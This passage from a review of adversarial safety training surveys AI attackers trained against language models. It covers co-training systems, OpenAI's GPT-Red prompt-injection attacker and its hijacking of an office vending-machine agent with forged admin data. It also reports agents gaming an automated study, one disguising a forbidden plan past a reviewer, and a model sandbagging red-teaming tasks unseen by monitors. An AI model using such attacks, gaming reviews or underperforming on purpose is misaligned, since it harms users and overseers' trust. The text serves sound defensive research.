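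Ministral's score on a test of graduate-level science fell from 71.2% to 66.2%, while the other three models' scores held steady or improved. All four models became slightly worse at following instructions, losing 1.3 to 2.1 points on one measure. Zheng and colleagues ran each comparison only once, so small differences may be noise.

ReSI also did better than A3 on nearly every safety test and better than MAGIC on most. But its lead cannot be credited to better attacks alone, because ReSI varies the attacks, the training method and the data mix together, and tries many combinations before choosing one.

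Only one round was accepted for Safin, two for Qwen and Ministral, and three for DeepSeek. Each run ended when no new version passed the checks in step 4. At that point, X-Teaming still succeeded against the models 17% to 43% of the time. A loop like this can run out of acceptable improvements long before the policy model's weaknesses are all fixed, as happened three years earlier with the simpler loop in *MART*.

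### Automated researchers that design the repair

ReSI's agent chooses among methods that people wrote. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) let AI agents devise their own. Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on one type of failure at a time. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, wrote the code and trained the policy model for about 30 minutes on a single processor. A separate program scored the result, and the agents could read one another's findings before trying again.

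The study covered ten failures, including jailbreaks and prompt injection. For jailbreaks, the policy model was Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, and the agents tried to improve its scores on three kinds of attack: a string of characters added to the request, a role-play persona and a rewording of the request. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

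$$\text{headroom closed} = \frac{s - s_0}{1 - s_0}$$

Here $s_0$ is the safety score before training and $s$ is the score after it, where 1 is perfect. Raising a score from 0.4 to 0.8 closes two-thirds of the gap to 1. The researchers combined the benchmark results with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so an agent could not score well by fixing only one kind of attack.

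The agents proposed 152 methods against jailbreaks, and the best closed 67% of the headroom. This typically took a combination of fine-tuning on safe answers and editing a part of the model's internal activity linked to refusals. The agents moved towards preference-based training when that worked better. The leading method also improved the model's score on StrongREJECT, a jailbreak benchmark that the agents never saw, and the gain carried over to a model 1.8 times as large. In a side experiment, agents that optimised for only one benchmark did not find a fix that generalised.

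People proposed seven ideas for the same jailbreak task, and the best closed about 10% of the headroom. The agents surpassed that result after 14.5 hours. The comparison favors the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the people had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing results. The agents' figure is also the best of 152 noisy scores, so it somewhat overstates their performance.

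A more serious weakness is that these runs did not check for over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests that look dangerous. A method was disqualified only if it damaged the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. A method that edits the model's tendency to refuse could therefore raise its jailbreak score partly by making the model refuse too much. Later experiments on larger models did include a check for over-refusal.

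One of these experiments used Claude Sonnet 5 to train an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some, but not most, of its safety-related training. Sonnet 5 could only create training data and had to address all ten failures together. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65% of the safety gap with about 2,400 examples. The released Opus 4.8 closed 72% after Anthropic's full training. Both figures come from an automated audit of the same ten failures Sonnet 5 worked on, so they do not show that 2,400 examples could replace the full training.

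The agents sometimes cheated, and a monitor flagged 39 of their 1,601 proposed methods (2.4%). In most of these cases, the agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance. Some agents also built training data that copied a benchmark's format, or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the flagged methods was among the study's reported winners.

This study automates designing the repair more than writing the attacks. Its rules barred the agents from writing training data themselves in the main experiments, so most methods used text that the policy model had generated.

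### Human and AI attacks at equal quantity

None of these experiments trained one copy of a model on human-written attacks and another on the same number of AI-written attacks, with everything else held constant. *Constitutional AI* mixed the two in every run. Ge and colleagues compared their model with Llama 2-Chat, for which more than 350 people had written attacks, and annotators found fewer violations in Llama 2-Chat's answers (4.2% against 8.0%). But Llama 2-Chat had also received far more training data and reinforcement learning from human feedback. ReSI compares three sources using 512 attacks from each, but all three are AI attackers. Chen and colleagues compared people with AI as designers of training methods, not as writers of attacks.

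The results therefore support the claim that training on AI-written attacks can make a policy model much safer, often with a modest loss of helpfulness. They don't show whether training on 10,000 AI-written attacks works better or worse than training on 10,000 human-written ones. They also don't show that AI attackers can work without human input, since *Constitutional AI*, *MART* and Deng's experiment all started from human examples.

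Researchers could run the missing experiment fairly simply by training copies of one model on human attacks, AI attacks and an equal mixture, using the same judge and the same harmless requests, and then testing each copy on new attacks from both people and AI. Anthropic's 42,496 human prompts would have been enough for a first version in 2022. A second version should hold the budget constant instead of the number of prompts, because AI attacks are so much cheaper that they could be better value even if the policy model learned less from each one.

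## Training experiments in which attacker and policy learn together

Co-training is meant to supply attacks that still work as the policy model improves. Four systems from 2025 and 2026 test this idea on open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters: Self-RedTeam, AdvGame, MAGIC and Safety Self-Play. All four made their models safer on public benchmarks, but much of the improvement did not depend on the attacker learning.

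### Self-RedTeam's results on five models

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and an abliterated copy of that Llama model, with its safety guardrails removed. They drew 26,000 seed prompts from WildJailbreak, half of them harmless, and used a separate classifier, WildGuard, as the judge. Reinforcement learning alone made the models worse at conversation, so in the main version they also fine-tuned the models on 30,000 examples with answers from the original model.

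The table gives results for this main version before and after training, as percentages. The attack columns show the share of attack prompts that drew a harmful answer. AlpacaEval 2 estimates how often a judge model prefers the model's answers to a stronger model's.

| Model | WildJailbreak attacks | HarmBench attacks | Disguised harmless requests answered | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.6 → 53.9 | 26.5 → 17.8 | 99.2 → 96.6 | 21.1 → 21.2 |
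| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4 → 48.9 | 27.8 → 16.1 | 99.2 → 97.9 | 33.4 → 34.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.2 → 37.2 | 13.1 → 6.4 | 99.2 → 96.9 | 36.9 → 38.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 → 21.4 | 25.9 → 14.4 | 98.4 → 93.6 | 24.7 → 21.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, abliterated | 99.1 → 24.0 | 65.4 → 22.1 | 99.2 → 80.6 | 19.7 → 16.3 |

WildJailbreak is closer to the training data because it also supplied the seeds. The HarmBench attacks are 1,500 ready-made prompts from 15 attack methods, many of them written against older models. Attack success rates fell by roughly a third to three-quarters on both. But WildJailbreak attacks still worked 21% to 54% of the time, so training stopped far short of the theorem's equilibrium, where none would work.

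Circuit breakers, an older defence that uses no attacker model, did about as well as Self-RedTeam on Llama. The method trains a model so that its internal activity breaks down when it begins to produce harmful text. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, the Llama model with circuit breakers was slightly better than the Self-RedTeam model at resisting HarmBench attacks, worse at resisting WildJailbreak attacks, and better at conversation. However, circuit breakers changed almost nothing on Qwen2.5-7B, while Self-RedTeam worked on both model families with the same settings.

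### Separate attackers and independent re-tests

AdvGame and MAGIC both give the attacker its own model. Paulus and colleagues trained AdvGame on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B using pairwise judgements, and used GPT-4o as the judge in the final tests. Wen and colleagues alternated between training MAGIC's two models, using 30,000 seed prompts from WildJailbreak, half of them harmless.

Before the game started, MAGIC trained its attacker on 8,800 disguised harmful requests from an existing benchmark, together with reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written to explain each disguise. The attacker also trained on disguised versions of 20,000 harmless requests. The policy model learned by reinforcement learning alone, without the extra fine-tuning that Self-RedTeam needed.

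Both groups also tested the Self-RedTeam version of Qwen2.5-7B that Liu and colleagues had published. The table shows their results alongside the original ones. DAN is a collection of jailbreaks that people shared online, many of which tell the model to play a character without rules.

| Tested by | Model | WildJailbreak attacks | HarmBench attacks | DAN attacks | Disguised harmless requests answered |
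|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Original Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4% | 27.8% | 39.0% | 99.2% |
| | Self-RedTeam | 48.9% | 16.1% | 22.2% | 97.9% |
| Paulus and colleagues | Original Qwen2.5-7B | 69.6% | 31.6% | 36.3% | 100% |
| | Self-RedTeam | 41.1% | 16.8% | 36.3% | 98.4% |
| | AdvGame | 8.5% | 4.7% | 10.3% | 94.4% |
| Wen and colleagues | Original Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1% | 36.3% | 32.7% | 99.2% |
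| | Self-RedTeam | 44.2% | 23.7% | 32.3% | 98.0% |
| | MAGIC | 19.8% | 5.5% | 4.3% | 96.8% |

The re-tests confirm Self-RedTeam's main result. The success rate of WildJailbreak attacks fell by about 40% in all three sets of tests, although the groups used different judges and started from different baselines. The improvement on DAN did not replicate. Both outside groups found almost no change, whereas Liu and colleagues had reported a drop from 39% to 22%. They say they scored DAN by its own labels rather than with a judge model, which may explain the difference.

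AdvGame and MAGIC look much stronger than Self-RedTeam, but each system's own developers ran the tests. AdvGame also used far more computing. Its training runs took up to 48 hours on 16 processors, or 768 processor-hours, while Self-RedTeam's took about two to four hours on four processors of the same type, or about 16 processor-hours at most. Neither paper shows how well Self-RedTeam would do with that much computing.

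AdvGame's Llama results were less even. The policy model learned to recognise its own attacker's disguised requests but remained vulnerable to DAN attacks, a well-known family of disguises written by people. The success rate of WildJailbreak attacks fell from 58.6% to 6.4%, but that of DAN attacks fell only from 49.3% to 42.0%. Three earlier defences for a very similar Llama model held the DAN success rate to 1% or less, though all three defended models scored lower than AdvGame's on conversation tests.

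### A disagreement over Llama

Paulus and colleagues had no published Self-RedTeam version of Llama, so they trained one with the public code. The model became much less useful. Its AlpacaEval score fell from 29.9% to 13.1%, and its score on ArenaHard, a similar test with harder questions, fell from 33.6% to 13.6%. It answered only 72.8% of disguised harmless requests. Liu and colleagues had reported that their own Llama model answered 93.6% of such requests and lost three points on AlpacaEval.

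The scores on knowledge and reasoning tests suggest an explanation. These are Paulus and colleagues' measurements.

| Test | Ordinary Llama | Abliterated Llama | Retrained Self-RedTeam |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 69.3 | 65.5 | 64.8 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 83.2 | 81.8 | 81.8 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 71.7 | 59.8 | 60.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (conversation) | 29.9 | 27.2 | 13.1 |

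On the first three tests, the retrained model performs almost the same as the abliterated Llama, so it may well have started from that copy. Self-RedTeam needs one model to play both attacker and defender, and Paulus and colleagues found that the ordinary Llama refuses to attack. They report only that they trained with the public code.

If this is right, the proper comparison is with Liu and colleagues' own abliterated model, which answered 80.6% of disguised harmless requests. That removes most of the disagreement about over-refusal, but it doesn't explain why the retrained model scored less than half as high as the abliterated Llama in conversation. Omitting the optional fine-tuning could explain that gap, since Liu and colleagues' abliterated model also fell from 19.2% to 10.5% on AlpacaEval without it.

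Wen and colleagues copied Self-RedTeam's Llama figures from the original paper, so their results cannot settle the matter. Developers using the method on Llama should therefore expect the outcome to depend heavily on the starting model and the added fine-tuning.

### Attacks developed against the trained models

The HarmBench attacks above were ready-made, so they could not exploit weaknesses specific to the trained models. Both outside groups also ran attack methods directly against each Qwen2.5-7B model. In PAIR, an attacker model reads the target's reply and revises its prompt. TAP explores several lines of revision at once and drops the weak ones. GCG uses the target's internal calculations to find a usually unreadable string of characters that makes the target comply. The table gives the share of HarmBench requests for which each method succeeded.

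| Tested by | Model | PAIR | TAP | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulus and colleagues | Original | 45.0% | 48.8% | 61.6% |
| | Self-RedTeam | 37.2% | 40.3% | 23.4% |
| | AdvGame | 7.2% | 10.0% | 25.3% |
| Wen and colleagues | Original | 44.4% | 63.8% | 43.9% |
| | Self-RedTeam | 31.9% | 40.0% | 22.5% |
| | MAGIC | 25.3% | 35.6% | 11.3% |

AdvGame has a large advantage over Self-RedTeam against the two attack methods that produce readable prompts, but none against GCG. This is consistent with AdvGame's training, which kept both models close to readable text. On Llama, AdvGame likewise reduced PAIR's success rate from 42.5% to 9.1%, but GCG's only from 42.8% to 24.4%.

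MAGIC's improvement is smaller here than on the ready-made attacks, partly because these attacks are harder and probably also because the judge changed. Wen and colleagues used the classifier Qwen3Guard as the judge during training and in most of their tests, but used GPT-4o for the tests in this table. On undisguised HarmBench requests, both judges classified about 25% of answers as harmful before training. After training, Qwen3Guard classified 1.9% as harmful, while GPT-4o classified 13.4% as harmful.

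Long conversations remain a weakness. In these tests X-Teaming, the multi-turn attack that Zheng and colleagues also used, had ten plans for each harmful request. Self-RedTeam training reduced its success rate against Liu and colleagues' three Qwen models from 88%, 88% and 76% to a still high 62%, 80% and 66%. Self-RedTeam's attacker sends only one message, so the policy model is never trained on conversations that change direction gradually. Wen and colleagues extended MAGIC's game to several turns by changing the attacker's instructions, but X-Teaming's success rate against Qwen2.5-7B fell only from 94.9% to 85.4%. In these figures, a request counts as broken if any of the ten plans works. When each attack prompt is counted separately, the success rate against Qwen2.5-7B fell from 50.7% to 43.0%.

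### Replaying past failures

Co-training can also make a policy model forget. Once the attacker moves on to a new tactic, nothing in the newest attacks reminds the policy model of the old one. Safety Self-Play, the system in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, therefore stores attacks that the policy model handled badly and harmful goals for which the attacker found no effective attack. It mixes some of these into later training, choosing the items with the highest values of

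$$(1-\bar r_i) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i+1}}$$

Here $\bar r_i$ is the reward, from 0 to 1, on the last attempt at item $i$, $n_i$ is the number of times the system has replayed that item, and $N$ is the number of items in the store. The first term favours items that earned a low reward on their last attempt, and the second favours items that the system has rarely replayed. The constant $c$ sets the balance between the two terms.

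Suppose the store holds 1,000 items and $c$ is 0.2. An item with a reward of 0.2 that the system has replayed nine times gets a value of 0.97. An item with a reward of 0.5 that the system has never replayed gets 1.03, so the system replays it first, even though the policy model handles it better. The system deletes an item once its reward rises above a threshold.

Training used 5,000 harmful goals and one model as both attacker and policy. In the main results, none of six attack methods succeeded more than 8.8% of the time after training on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On Qwen2.5-7B, PAIR's success rate fell from 80.4% to 2.4%. The success rate of one attack on the Vicuna model is uncertain, because the main results give 5.1% and a later comparison in the same paper gives 10.1%.

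Without replay, attack success rates on Qwen rose from 1.3–3.0% to 4.3–5.8%. Using separate models for the two roles raised them further, to 4.9–7.1%. This contradicts the view in AdvGame and MAGIC that sharing weights does harm, although differences of a few points between systems this safe are weak evidence either way.

The Qwen model also lost general ability, with its scores falling by between 1.6 and 6.9 points on all six tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge. The largest drop was on MMLU, where the score of AdvGame's Qwen model did not change. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* describes its own results as preserving high performance, which is fair only in comparison with the other defences it tested.

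### Refusals of harmless requests

Safety Self-Play gives the policy model no reward for answering harmless requests. All its training goals are harmful, and the policy's score depends only on how harmful its answer is, so refusing everything would earn the maximum. The trained models refused 24% to 25% of the safe prompts in OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal. Four other defences had higher refusal rates, but the paper gives no figure for the untrained models, so readers cannot tell how much training raised the rate.

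The other three systems include harmless requests and disguise them too, with uneven results. After training, AdvGame's Llama model refused more harmless requests written like jailbreaks, but fewer plain ones that contain alarming words. It answered 69.9% of WildJailbreak's disguised harmless requests, down from 98.8%, and 88.0% of the 250 plain requests in XSTest, up from 84.4%.

Paulus and colleagues blame the weak Llama attacker for the extra refusals. They suggest adding ready-made disguised harmless prompts to the training data, but left such prompts out of their own experiments so that the results would reflect only the game.

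MAGIC's results fit this explanation. Its attacker was trained on thousands of disguised harmless requests before the joint training began, and the resulting Llama model answered 96.8% of the disguised harmless requests in WildJailbreak, down from 99.2%. This is suggestive at most, because Wen and colleagues also changed many other things. Results from a version of MAGIC with no attacker, in which Qwen2.5-7B trained only on plain requests, also fit the explanation. That model answered 99.6% of XSTest's prompts but only 49.6% of the disguised harmless requests.

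Letting the policy model reason privately before it answers can also reduce or increase over-refusal, depending on the system. Self-RedTeam's Llama model answered 52.8% of disguised harmless requests without such reasoning and 85.2% with it. Fine-tuning on ordinary answers brought the figure to 93.6%. On Qwen2.5-14B, reasoning made almost no difference. In MAGIC, the share of XSTest prompts that the Qwen policy model answered fell from 94.5% to 70.0% when Wen and colleagues had it reason first.

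A model can resist most attacks and still fail to answer many harmless requests. Paulus and colleagues also tried a version of AdvGame that scores answers one at a time and uses a different training algorithm. On Llama, it cut the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks to 1.5% and of DAN attacks to 0.3%, far lower than with the main version, but the model answered only 45.6% of the disguised harmless requests.

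### Variety of the attacks

Liu and colleagues also tested whether training the policy model alongside the attacker prevents mode collapse in the attacker. They took about 250 attacks from the end of each training run and had GPT-4o assign each one to the closest of 35 known tactics. When the attacker trained against a fixed policy model, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic, embedding the request in a detailed context. When the two models trained together, the most common tactic accounted for 29.8% of attacks, and three tactics each accounted for about a quarter or more.

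The researchers summarised the spread as an effective number of tactics, $2^H$, where

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

and $p_k$ is the share of attacks that use tactic $k$. Four equally common tactics give exactly 4, and a single tactic gives 1. The figure was 1.9 for the attacker that trained alone and 4.6 for the co-trained one.

Co-training seems to preserve variety more than create it. The co-trained attacker's prompts were only about 4% more varied than the untrained attacker's, as measured by embeddings. In Tava's experiments, attacks on the same goal even lost more than a third of their spread during co-training. The two results are compatible, because attacks on many different goals can look varied as a set even if the attacker treats each goal in much the same way.

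Wen and colleagues had taught MAGIC's attacker 20 ways to disguise a request, each on its own, and during training it began to combine them in some new ways, for instance by giving the model a role to play and also translating the request. They also tested attackers from different stages of training against policy models from different stages. The attacker improved early on, but the policy model then overtook it, and the attacks succeeded less and less often.

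### Fixed attacks against a learning attacker

Three of the systems have a version trained on fixed attacks. The table shows the success of WildJailbreak attacks before training, after training on fixed attacks, and after training against a learning attacker. The last column gives the drop after training on fixed attacks as a share of the drop after training against a learning attacker. The Self-RedTeam figures include the added fine-tuning.

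| System and model | Before | Fixed attacks | Learning attacker | Share of drop from fixed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam, Qwen2.5-3B | 86.6% | 65.5% | 53.9% | 65% |
| Self-RedTeam, Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4% | 56.6% | 48.9% | 79% |
| Self-RedTeam, Qwen2.5-14B | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% | 64% |
| Self-RedTeam, Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5% | 25.9% | 21.4% | 90% |
| Self-RedTeam, abliterated Llama | 99.1% | 43.2% | 24.0% | 74% |
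| AdvGame, Qwen2.5-7B | 69.6% | 16.6% | 8.5% | 87% |
| MAGIC, Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1% | 12.7% | 19.8% | 114% |

In Self-RedTeam and AdvGame, fixed attacks account for roughly two-thirds to nine-tenths of the improvement. The rest comes from letting the attacker learn, which in AdvGame halved the number of WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded.

The benefit of a learning attacker is much smaller on attacks that are less like the training data. HarmBench attacks succeeded against AdvGame's Qwen model 5.1% of the time with a fixed attacker and 4.7% with a learning one. In Self-RedTeam, the learning attacker improved the HarmBench result by 2.0 points on Qwen2.5-14B and 1.5 points on the 3B model, but made it slightly worse on Qwen2.5-7B and the ordinary Llama. All four ordinary models also did slightly worse on DAN with the learning attacker than with fixed attacks. In AdvGame, however, a learning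 attacker reduced the success rate of DAN attacks from 15.0% to 10.3%.

The three comparisons also differ in what "fixed" means. AdvGame's fixed attacker still rewrites every seed and learns to produce the right format, but it gets no reward for attacks that work. Self-RedTeam's fixed prompts appear to be plain WildJailbreak requests with no disguise. Its comparison therefore combines two changes, adding disguises and letting the attacker learn, and probably overstates the benefit of learning. AdvGame's experiment isolates that benefit better, although it covers only one model.

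In MAGIC, attacks succeeded more often when the attacker kept learning, which seems to be the opposite result. But the policy trained against the frozen attacker was also more cautious, refusing 8.4% of disguised harmless requests, compared with 3.2% for the policy trained against the learning attacker. Adding the two error rates gives nearly equal totals of 21.1 points for the frozen attacker and 23.0 for the learning one. The benefit of the learning attacker was clearer on other tests, where the share of XSTest prompts answered rose from 81.2% to 94.5% and the AlpacaEval score rose from 23.5% to 33.2%. MAGIC's frozen attacker had already been trained on 20 kinds of disguise, so it had less to gain from further learning than an ordinary model would.

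In Self-RedTeam, by contrast, every model refused disguised harmless requests somewhat more often when trained against the learning attacker than when trained against fixed attacks. The difference was two points or less for the four ordinary models and nearly nine points for the abliterated one. A small part of the learning attacker's safety advantage may therefore come from making models more cautious in general.

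Fine-tuning on ordinary answers also shrinks co-training's advantage. Without fine-tuning, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against Qwen2.5-14B 51.4% of the time after training on fixed prompts and 27.2% after co-training, a gap of 24 points. The gap was 13 points with fine-tuning. But the larger gap comes from models that few developers would want to release, since both scored below 23% on AlpacaEval, down from 36.9%.

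Training the attacker and policy together adds only modest training time, at least when one model plays both roles. Liu and colleagues found that adding the fine-tuning cut the extra training time from 44–48% to about 15% on Qwen2.5-7B and practically nothing on Llama. None of the papers reports trying the obvious alternative of spending the same extra time on a larger or more varied set of fixed attacks.

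In AdvGame, two other design choices mattered more than whether the attacker learned. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 30.8% of the time when the judge scored answers separately instead of comparing them, and 49.5% of the time when the training text came from the current models instead of from copies with averaged weights. Freezing the attacker did the least damage of the three changes, with a success rate of 16.6%. A developer with a badly tuned training loop would therefore gain more from fixing it than from adding a learning attacker.

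These results come from small models that were easy to attack, mostly on public benchmarks that draw on the same few datasets. Before training, WildJailbreak attacks worked on these models more than half of the time, so even fixed prompts produced plenty of failures to learn from. A current frontier model resists most ready-made attacks, so fixed prompts would produce few useful pairs of answers. A learning attacker could help considerably more in that case, but none of these four experiments tested a frontier model.

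## What developers report from training deployed models

In July 2026 OpenAI reported that it had trained an AI attacker, GPT-Red, at very large scale and used its attacks to train a frontier model, GPT-5.6, the kind of experiment that the work on small open models lacked. OpenAI calls this the largest safety training run that any developer has documented for a language model. Nearly all the published results concern prompt injection, so they are only indirect evidence about harmful requests. Other developers also use AI attackers, but often to test a model or improve a separate filter, which leaves the model itself unchanged.

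### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. OpenAI trained it with about as much compute as it had used for reinforcement learning on its recent production models. OpenAI also included ordinary training tasks so that GPT-Red would remain honest and good at following instructions.

Most of the attack scenarios were converted from tasks that OpenAI already used to train its assistants. The training program starts a policy model on a task, such as answering a question from web pages, and pauses the model just before it reads outside material. GPT-Red can then edit one item of that material. It receives the user's latest message, the item's original text, and a goal, such as making the policy model send private data to an outside address. The policy model then resumes and reads the edited item.

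GPT-Red can practice an attack on the policy model before making its final attempt, and only the final attempt can earn reward. While practicing, it can write small programs that try many variants at once. In one scenario, where the policy model was guarding a secret four-digit number, GPT-Red learned to narrow down the possibilities one question at a time.

In other scenarios, which had no outside material, a system message set a rule, such as never revealing a PIN, and GPT-Red wrote a user message meant to make the policy model break it. In another set, GPT-Red had to deliver its instruction as a picture, such as an advertisement on a web page or a scanned document. A picture that replaced a real document had to keep the facts needed for the user's task.

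The training carried over to at least one live system. An AI agent ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, taking orders and setting prices over a chat service. GPT-Red practised on a simulation of the agent and then attacked the real one. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50 as well, and cancel another customer's order. The attack relied on forged data that made the message appear to come from an administrator.

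### Why several opponents kept the attacks varied

OpenAI reduced mode collapse in GPT-Red by training it against many policy models, especially ones that were robust to different kinds of attack.

A made-up example shows why this helps. Suppose tactic A works 80% of the time against one policy model and 10% against another, while tactic B works 20% and 70% of the time. Reinforcement learning will push an attacker that faces only the first model to always use A. If the attacker faces both models equally often, always using either tactic succeeds 45% of the time. Probing the model first and then picking the right tactic succeeds 75% of the time, so training encourages variety without a separate reward for it.

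This works only if the opponents have different weaknesses. If one tactic beat all of them, the attacker could still converge on it. This is a real possibility, because one attack GPT-Red discovered, planting text that resembles a model's own reasoning, worked reliably against a wide range of models.

OpenAI also compared attackers from different stages of a training run in which the attacker and the policy model both learned. Later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones at breaking every version of the policy model, so they had not forgotten how to break the older versions. Attackers trained against a fixed policy model did well mainly against that model and were more likely to collapse.

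### Training GPT-5.6 on the attacks

OpenAI included GPT-Red's prompt injections among the many tasks in GPT-5.6's reinforcement learning. It ran each attack in one collection several times against a policy model, then divided the collection by average success rate. The weaker half went into training and the stronger half into a test set. This split tests whether training on weaker attacks protects against stronger ones, which a random split would not do because both sets would contain equally strong attacks. This is also closer to what developers face, since the attacks that matter most after release may be stronger than any found before it.

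The split has two weaknesses. First, the same attacker wrote both halves, so they may share patterns that outsiders' attacks lack. Second, some attacks were probably ranked in the stronger half because they exploited quirks of the model used for the ranking, and these would tend to fail against GPT-5.6 even if it had learned nothing from the weaker half. This second weakness could raise the final score, but it can't easily explain the improvement OpenAI also saw during training.

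OpenAI also kept one dataset out of training in each high-level area, such as web search, and it excluded software work by agents altogether. The table gives the main results.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | What was new to the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger attacks, held-out datasets and software work | Attacks, tasks or a whole area of use | Resistance rose to between just over 50% and 89% |
| GPT-Red attacking in scenarios from a public competition | The scenarios, but not the attacker | Under 4% of attacks succeeded |
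| Human attacks from the same competition, replayed | The scenarios and the human attackers | No successes, after correction of one grading error |
| Text imitating the model's own reasoning | Attacks from a specialised attacker | Resistance of 95.9%, against 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

GPT-5.6 improved on a more recent baseline, failing one-sixth as often as GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's hardest benchmark for direct prompt injection, in which the user writes the attack. GPT-5.5 was four months older (The Hacker News, 2026). A sixfold reduction could be from 30% to 5% or from 3% to 0.5%, so it's less informative than the rates in the table.

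The 50% to 89% range is the most useful result for judging how far the training generalises. On the hardest of these sets, GPT-5.6 still failed almost half the time. Some of those failures come from errors in the labels or scoring. OpenAI says such errors can keep any model from reaching 100%, but it doesn't say how many failures they caused.

The rate of under 4% is an average over attempts, and a real attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance, 20 attempts would succeed at least once 56% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because attacks succeed easily on some targets and hardly ever on others, but persistence can still matter. According to VentureBeat, a single injection against Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model was operating a graphical interface without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt,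 the rate was 78.6%. In a restricted coding environment, 200 attempts produced no successes.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 without outside safeguards, so a deployed product should be harder to attack. But GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks by GPT-Red, the same attacker used in the test, and a different attacker of equal skill might do better. The perfect score against human attacks doesn't rule this out, because people wrote those attacks in 2025, before GPT-5.6 existed, and could not adapt them to it.

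### Other explanations for the improvement

The rise from 5.2% to 95.9% may not be due entirely to GPT-Red, because the two models differ in much more than their exposure to it. GPT-5.1 had substantial robustness training, including in which instructions outrank others, but none on attacks from a strong AI attacker. Several releases separate it from GPT-5.6, and a more capable model may also be better at noticing that a web page contains an instruction the user never gave. OpenAI would have to train a second copy of GPT-5.6 without the attacks to isolate their effect, and it doesn't report doing so.

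It did run a controlled comparison on a smaller GPT-5 model. One version trained against an attacker that only followed a prompt, another against a similar attacker that could also query the policy model, and a third against an attacker that kept learning during training. The third version improved fastest and ended up the most robust on held-out tests of direct prompt injection. In Self-RedTeam and AdvGame, by contrast, most of the gain came from fixed attacks.

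This is the best evidence so far that a learning attacker helps with a model that is already hard to attack, but it may exaggerate the benefit. Five of the six direct-injection benchmarks that OpenAI describes consist largely of attacks collected from OpenAI's own trained attackers. A policy model trained against such an attacker would be better prepared for them. The sixth, Tensor Trust, comes from an online game in which people try to talk a model into granting access.

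Training nearly eliminated attacks that imitate a model's reasoning, which shows that it can close a weakness once an attacker has found it. The scores on held-out sets are better evidence about weaknesses that GPT-Red did not find, and they are much lower than 95.9%.

OpenAI hopes for a self-reinforcing cycle in which attackers improve by training against more robust models, and better attackers help make the next models more robust. This gets harder each round as fewer attacks succeed. At a 4% success rate, the attacker rarely earns a reward, and two answers to the same attack differ in outcome only about 8% of the time. The next attacker would have to be considerably better, or make many more attempts, to supply as many useful examples as before.

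The attacker model would also have to make a full effort. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, reported that GPT-6 Astra, a later model, had underperformed on safety research tasks and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. An attacker that held back in this way would produce weak attacks for training and, when used as a tester, make the policy model look safer than it was.

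### From prompt injection to harmful requests

GPT-Red also trained on jailbreaks, with a different reward. It tries to steer a conversation, in one message or over several, towards help that OpenAI's rules forbid. For example, a conversation about fixing a software bug might drift towards writing malware. Jailbreaks have no secret number whose appearance proves that the attack worked, so a judge scores the policy model's answer against a *rubric*, a list of criteria describing a maximally harmful answer to that request. GPT-Red learns to raise this score, while the policy model learns to lower it.

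A graded score is useful when complete successes are rare. If one answer meets two of ten criteria and another meets five, a judge that only checks for full compliance would give them the same score. The rubric gives them 0.2 and 0.5, so both models can learn from the difference.

OpenAI added two filters to keep GPT-Red from earning reward too easily. One rejects requests to make only a superficial change, such as a translation, to forbidden material already in the attack, because the user would learn nothing new from the answer. The other rejects attacks that don't resemble a plausible conversation with a user.

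As in Safety Self-Play, a flat refusal gets the best possible score under this rubric, so training also needs something that discourages needless refusals, such as ordinary tasks or harmless requests disguised as harmful ones.

The results for GPT-5.6 also don't show whether the jailbreak scenarios helped, because the attacks that OpenAI describes adding to its training and the tests it reports were all prompt injections. OpenAI plans to give GPT-Red more training on jailbreaks, which have made up a smaller share of its training so far.

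The training method probably carries over from prompt injection to jailbreaks, since rehearsal, varied opponents and the conversion of ordinary tasks don't depend on prompt injection. The jailbreak scenarios already use rehearsal and varied opponents. Some of the learned resistance may carry over too. Certain jailbreaks rely on forged system messages or on text made to look like the model's own reasoning, and a model that has learned to resist these in prompt injections should be harder to fool with them in jailbreaks, whatever the request.

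Resisting injections and handling harmful requests depend mainly on different skills, however. A model can resist most injections by learning that text in an email or web page has no authority to give it orders, without deciding whether the orders are dangerous. A harmful request usually comes from the user, whose instructions the model is normally supposed to follow, so the model has to judge the content. A student and a poisoner may ask the same chemistry question, and knowing who is allowed to give instructions won't help the model tell them apart. The improvement from 5.2% to 95.9% therefore doesn't predict how well harmlessness training will work.

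### Gemini and Atlas

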